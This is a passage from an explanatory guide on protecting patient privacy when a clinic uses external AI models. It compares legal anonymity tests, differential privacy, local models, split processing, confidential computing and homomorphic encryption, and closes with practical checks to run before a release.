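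The other route is *expert determination*, in which a person with statistical expertise concludes that the risk of re-identification is very small and documents why. The rule sets no numerical threshold. This route costs more than a checklist but can keep more useful detail, such as exact visit dates, if the expert is satisfied that the rest of the file offsets the added risk. The expert considers what an "anticipated recipient" could do with reasonably available information. This is narrower than the European list of attackers, because a thief who breaks into the provider's logs is unlikely to count as an anticipated recipient.

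If the records meet neither standard, the provider has to sign a *business associate agreement* before it receives them. This contract limits what the provider may do with the data and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. A clinic needs one whenever an outside company creates, receives, stores or transmits identifiable health information on its behalf, with narrow exceptions such as the postal service. The US health department said in 2016 that a cloud company needs one even if it holds only encrypted records and has no key. A clinic that uses an external model to remove names from its notes also needs one, because the model receives the names. Records that meet either standard need no agreement.

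### Where a legal test and an attack come apart

The clinic could send this row under Safe Harbor: P-2207, woman, born 1952, emphysema, retired postmistress, keeps bees. HIPAA allows the clinic to use a code to find the patient again, as long as the code isn't derived from information about her and the clinic doesn't disclose the key. Former jobs and hobbies are not on the list of 18 identifiers that must be removed, but many people in her town could identify her from them. The only legal obstacle is the condition that the clinic must not actually know that the remaining information could identify her, which depends on whether anyone there has noticed how recognisable she is.

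The list also dates from 2000, long before an AI agent could search the web for a retired postmistress who keeps bees. The European test takes new technology into account, and the EDPB says that anonymous data becomes personal again if the likelihood of identification rises far enough. The European test is therefore better suited to attacks that keep improving, but it is hard to act on once the clinic has sent the data. The clinic can reclassify its own copy, but may be unable to recall one that an independent recipient has passed on.

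Data can also fail the legal test for anonymity even when an attack is very unlikely. If the clinic sends P-2207's blood pressure readings, and nothing else about her, to a provider that stores nothing, the provider's staff have almost no chance of identifying her. The readings are still personal data in Europe because the clinic can look up who P-2207 is.

Some harmful disclosures fall outside these laws because they concern companies rather than people. For example, neither the GDPR nor HIPAA stops the provider from working out a firm's profit margins from its disguised jacket prices. The firm has to rely on its contract, on trade-secret law, and on not sending the figures.

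## When a formal guarantee is needed and when other measures fit better

A release can pass every legal test and still expose someone, so the clinic also has to judge how much protection each release needs. That depends mostly on six facts about the release.

| Fact about the release | Simpler measures usually suffice | A formal guarantee is usually worth the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of figures | Far fewer than the people they describe | As many as the people, or more |
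| Smallest group | Hundreds | A handful |
| Frequency | Once | Daily, or whenever someone asks |
| Recipients | One provider under contract | Anyone |
| Can outsiders add records? | No | Yes, for example through a public form |
| Side information | Few people hold matching details | Neighbours, former staff or insurers hold them |

No single row of the table decides whether a formal guarantee is needed. Twenty-four totals about 4,000 patients would be fairly safe even if the clinic published them, while an exact total for two people is unsafe almost anywhere. The clinic largely controls the first five facts but can only guess at side information, so when it is unsure, it should be stricter about those five. The table also assumes that the question concerns a group, which isn't true of all the clinic's questions.

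### A question about one patient

Suppose Ruth Odell has fallen twice since starting a new prescription, and her doctor wants to ask an external model whether her medicines could be causing the falls. The model needs her age, her medicines and doses, her kidney function and the timing of the falls.

Aggregation can't help, because the answer depends on her particular combination. Figures for a group large enough to hide her would not reflect that combination, and a group defined by it would probably contain only her.

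Differential privacy would protect Ruth only by making the prompt nearly useless, as it would with any single prompt. Sending ten yes-or-no facts with a 95% chance that all are right would take a total ε of about 53, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. Grötzner and Tippe, in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, point out that noise on individual words can also stop computer code in a prompt from running.

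The clinic therefore has to control who sees the prompt. The doctor can first leave out Ruth's name, the bees and the calendar dates, since "three weeks after starting the tablets" is enough. The clinic can then rely on a contract that bars the provider from storing anything, or use one of four technical arrangements.

### A local model

A *local model* runs on the clinic's own computers, so the note doesn't reach an outside provider, its reviewers or its logs. The clinic's staff, and anyone who breaks into its network, could still see the note.

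Small models need little equipment. *PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran models with 3 to 8 billion weights on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) ran a 30-billion-weight model on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The model produced about 990 *tokens* (words or parts of words) per second across all its users, which is plenty for a clinic.

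The quality of the answers is the bigger worry. Grötzner and Tippe concluded that models with fewer than 20 billion weights fall short even at finding the details in a prompt that could identify someone. Judging medicines is a different task, so the clinic would have to test a local model itself, for instance on 50 past cases where it already knows the answer.

### Passing on only part of the task

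In *split processing*, a local model handles the private part of a task and sends the external model only what it needs. Seeam and colleagues tested this on 100 invented requests to find a medical provider. Their program changes each outgoing prompt in three steps:

1. It keeps names, phone numbers and insurance numbers on the user's device.
2. It drops details the search doesn't need, such as leftovers from earlier tasks.
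3. It makes the rest less exact, so that an address becomes a neighbourhood and a symptom becomes a type of service.

The external model returns a list of providers, and the local model chooses among them using the exact address and diary, which it never sent. The table compares this method with sending the prompt unchanged and with two simpler defences. The first column of figures comes from a test in which an LLM tried to recover the private details from what the external model received.

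| Prompt sent to the external model | Private details recovered | Requests revealing a sensitive fact | Requests answered usefully by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.3% | 96% | 87% |
| Redacted with Presidio | 29.3% | 94% | 73% |
| Rewritten freely by the local model | 39.6% | 97% | 86% |
| Changed in the three steps | 23.1% | 88% | 82% |

The three steps gave the best protection with a small loss of usefulness, but 88% of the requests still revealed at least one sensitive fact. The method also suits provider searches unusually well, because most private details matter only after the search. By contrast, the doctor's question about Ruth's falls is about the medicines and doses.

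Grötzner and Tippe found this limit with a gateway in which an LLM replaces identifying details with more general ones. They tested it with a powerful model in place of a local one. The gateway neutralised about 90% of the trade secrets that could be inferred from context, against 3% for Presidio, but it made the answers to 18% of prompts more or less useless. In some technical prompts, it had generalised the name of a program but kept an error code that meant nothing without that name, just as a dose would mean nothing without the name of the medicine.

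### Protected hardware

*Confidential computing* runs the model on someone else's machines while trying to keep the owner of those machines out. Anthropic's paper on the subject says this takes isolated memory, proof of which software is running, and limits on the operator's access. A typical exchange has three steps:

1. The processor encrypts the memory of one virtual machine, so the cloud company's own software can't read it. Recent Nvidia GPUs extend the protection to the chips that run the model.
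2. The hardware signs a report of the software it has loaded, which is called *attestation*.
3. The clinic's computer checks the report, then sends the note over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine.

The software inside could still keep a log, so someone the clinic trusts has to know what that software does. Microsoft, Meta and Google are deploying such systems at production scale, according to *OTRO* (2026), and Meta uses its own to summarise WhatsApp messages. InfoQ (2025) reported that Google's system keeps inputs only as long as it needs them to answer, but *OpenPcc* (2026) describes the system's assurances as difficult to verify.

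The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on the set-up. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on H100 GPUs. The two models that Wang and colleagues tested produced 15% and 17% fewer tokens per second. (Their paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed.) Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1% to 3% on newer GPUs with careful configuration, and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in the field, but even their worst figure would be acceptable for a clinic.

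Security is the more serious problem. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The processor always encrypts the same data in the same way, so patterns in the memory traffic revealed a secret key used to certify attestation reports. They extracted the key from fully updated Intel machines and used it to pass off unprotected machines as protected ones, even in checks of Nvidia GPUs. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope, and Intel has indicated that it can't fix its current processors with an update.

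Other attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the secret from which an older AMD server processor, EPYC Milan, derives its attestation keys. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, recovered prompts almost word for word from a protected Intel machine by watching which parts of memory the model used. Their attack works only on software that saves time by skipping inactive parts of the network. It also requires the model's weights, which a provider running its own model on its own servers would already have.

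Protected hardware is therefore a good defence against curious staff and most intruders. If the software stores nothing, there are also no logs for a court to demand. The hardware is a weaker defence against a provider determined to cheat, because the provider has physical access to the machines.

### Computation on encrypted data

With *fully homomorphic encryption*, the clinic would encrypt the note, the provider would run the model on the encrypted data, and the clinic would decrypt the answer. Even a dishonest provider could not learn what was in the note.

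The method is still far too slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) needed 94.5 seconds on one H100 GPU to process a 128-token prompt, roughly 100 words, with the small open model Llama-3-8B. Eight newer GPUs took 21.6 seconds. Writing the answer takes much longer. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.2 minutes per token on one A100, an older GPU, so a 200-token answer would take about 17 hours.

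*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports less than 100 seconds per token for an earlier method. That method took 8.2 minutes when the *ROSETTA* team, which includes some of the same people, rebuilt it in its own software. Even at 100 seconds per token, the doctor would wait more than five hours for an answer from a model small enough to run on a laptop.

For Ruth's question, the clinic should trim the prompt and send it to a provider that stores nothing, preferably on protected hardware. If a leak to even one determined insider would be disastrous, for example because the patient is a public figure with HIV, a local model is the safer choice even if its answer is worse.

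### One small table under contract

The clinic doesn't need a formal guarantee because it sends its table of 24 missed-appointment figures once, to one provider, and outsiders can't add patients to the appointment system. A minimum group size, rounding and an ordinary business contract are enough, provided the clinic merges any groups that turn out to be tiny, as women smokers over 70 might.

Noise would also change the figures very little. If each figure counts the patients in one group who missed a visit, noise at ε = 1 would usually change it by 3 or less, and the groups average 167 people. A clinic that expects to send more tables later might as well add noise now.

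### An agent that queries the records every day

Suppose the clinic instead connects an agent to its database and lets managers ask whatever they like. At 20 questions per working day, the agent would request about 5,000 figures a year, more than one per patient. Patients join and leave the lists between questions, and anyone who gets access to the agent can choose which groups to ask about, as analysts could with Diffix. A contract and a minimum group size aren't enough here, because answers that each look harmless can together reveal information about individual patients.

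This case needs a formal guarantee, but adding noise to every answer would make the tool useless. With a total ε of 1 for the year and δ = 0.00001, each of the 5,000 counts would need noise with a standard deviation of about 264, more than four times the number of patients with emphysema (57).

The clinic can avoid this by publishing a noisy table internally once a month and letting the agent read only that. If each patient appears in one of the 24 groups, 12 monthly tables on the same budget need noise with a standard deviation of about 13 per count, or 8% of a typical group. The agent can read the table thousands of times without using more of the budget.

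Some requests, such as "Whom should we phone tomorrow?", can't be answered from a table because the answer is a list of names. The clinic should handle these requests like the question about Ruth, with a local model or protected hardware, and only for staff who are already allowed to see the records.

### Figures for publication

When the clinic publishes figures, the recipients include Ruth's neighbours, former receptionists and anyone who obtains a matching dataset ten years later. The clinic can't withdraw the figures or hold readers to a contract.

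A few totals about the whole clinic don't need a formal guarantee. If the clinic writes in its annual report that 900 patients smoke and that smokers miss twice as many follow-ups, the minimum group size and a check against last year's report are enough. The clinic needs a guarantee if it publishes detailed tables, such as diagnoses by age, sex and postcode area, or if it updates them regularly. The noise added for the guarantee distorts small counts most, so the clinic mainly loses accuracy in the figures that would have exposed somebody.

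The clinic also needs a formal guarantee, or people to write the descriptions, if it publishes descriptions drawn from its public feedback form. Anyone could plant messages in that form, as in the attack on Clio.

### Fine-tuning on notes

Fine-tuning scores badly on nearly every row of the table, and users can question the model as often as they like.

The clinic should first check whether it needs to train a model at all, since counts of the likely causes may be enough to explain the missed appointments. If it does train one, and only the three analysts who can already read the notes will use it, strict account control and prompt deletion are reasonable substitutes for a formal guarantee.

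If the model will answer patients or other clinics, the clinic should train it with differential privacy, counting everything from one patient as a single contribution, and test whether it is still accurate enough. If it isn't, the clinic shouldn't share it. With or without differential privacy, the training program has to read the notes, so the clinic should run it on its own computers, on protected hardware or with a provider it would trust with the notes themselves.

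### The case against formal guarantees

Domingo-Ferrer argues that most published attacks on trained models would be much less effective in the real world. He says that releasing a model differs from releasing its training data because someone has to mount an attack to learn anything about the data.

He also argues that people can usually deny being in the training data, because the record an attacker detects may belong to someone similar. If the data covers the whole population, the attacker learns nothing new by detecting a record. An attacker can infer a person's income only if all the matching records show similar incomes. Organisations can strengthen both protections by training on a random sample of people and keeping the confidential values varied. The most accurate tests also take a lot of computation, because the attacker has to train several extra models for comparison.

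He has similar doubts about reconstructing training data. An attacker can't test every version of a long record, and the most likely guesses are common combinations, which are the least sensitive. Another method rebuilds images or text from the updates made during training, but outsiders normally see those updates only when several parties train a model together. Even an attacker who produces a plausible record usually can't confirm it without the original data.

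Some attacks infer a property of the whole dataset, such as that most of the images show white men. This reveals little about any one person. He concludes that defences that badly reduce usefulness may often be unnecessary. He includes differential privacy among these, since it can lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

Desfontaines draws the opposite lesson from the attack on Clio. He writes that people very easily convince themselves that improvised protections work better than they do. Clio's designers had not considered planted chats, although researchers had known for decades that attackers who can add records can get around minimum group sizes. Attacks that the designers had not prevented also broke Diffix and the k-anonymous file of Harvard and MIT students. A proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as its assumptions hold and the software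 follows it. Preempt's software did not follow its proof.

The two positions are closer than they sound, since Desfontaines accepts that people can do without differential privacy if they explain why. Domingo-Ferrer's conditions are a good source of explanations, but only some of them hold for the clinic:

- **Ruth's falls.** Neither argument applies, because the provider doesn't need an attack to read a prompt.
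- **The table of 24 figures.** The sceptical view is right. No future method can extract 4,000 records from 24 numbers, so unforeseen attacks are a small worry too.
- **The agent.** The sceptical view fails. An attacker working from totals can check a reconstruction, because it has to fit every total, and the census researchers could prove which blocks had only one solution. Domingo-Ferrer notes that many databases may fit the same statistics, but someone who chooses the questions can keep asking until very few do.
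- **The published figures.** The sceptical view holds for a few large totals. For detailed tables, unforeseen attacks matter more than in any other case, because the clinic can't take the tables back.
- **The fine-tuned model.** Domingo-Ferrer himself cites a study in which membership tests barely beat guessing on the original training data of language models but worked far better on fine-tuning data. If all the notes come from one addiction programme, every record shares the sensitive fact. A distinctive detail such as the bees also makes it hard to claim that the record belongs to someone similar. The cost of the attack is his best remaining point, and it would deter a neighbour more than an insurer.

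### Checks before sending

The clinic can run five checks on any release. None of them requires a specialist, though the second is easier with one.

1. **Count the figures against the people.** Divide the number of figures by the number of people they describe, and repeat this for the smallest group that has its own set of figures. With one independent figure for every ten people, a membership test that wrongly flags 5% of outsiders would catch only about 9% of members. With ten figures per person, it would catch nearly all of them.

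2. **Attempt subtraction.** Take every pair of totals in which one group contains the other, including totals from earlier releases, and subtract. If any difference describes fewer people than the minimum group size, change the release. For larger tables, a general-purpose solver can look for two different sets of records that both fit the figures. If a record stays the same in every set that fits, the table exposes it.

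3. **Search for unique rows.** In a masked file, group the rows by all the quasi-identifiers at once, including visit dates, and look for small groups. Grötzner and Tippe aim for at least five people who fit any description, following common practice, and note that Hungary's statistical office uses a minimum of three. In free text, search the original notes for the most unusual phrases that remain.

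4. **Run a re-identification test.** Grötzner and Tippe base their method on the UK regulator's "motivated intruder", a competent person with access to the internet, public records and AI tools. The clinic could give such a person 50 masked records and a day to name the patients, then check the answers against its key. It should also ask a long-standing local resident on its staff, who will recognise things a stranger would miss. Any AI tool in the test has to run locally or under the same contract, or the test itself becomes a disclosure. If the testers name nobody in 50 randomly chosen records, the true rate could still be almost 6%, or about 230 of the 4,000 patients. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 records.

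5. **Total the releases over time.** Keep one list for all providers and publications, recording the date, the recipient, the patients covered, the exact figures and any ε spent. Before each new release, add it to the list and repeat the first two checks on everything that covers the same patients. The afternoon update to the lung list would have passed any check on its own.
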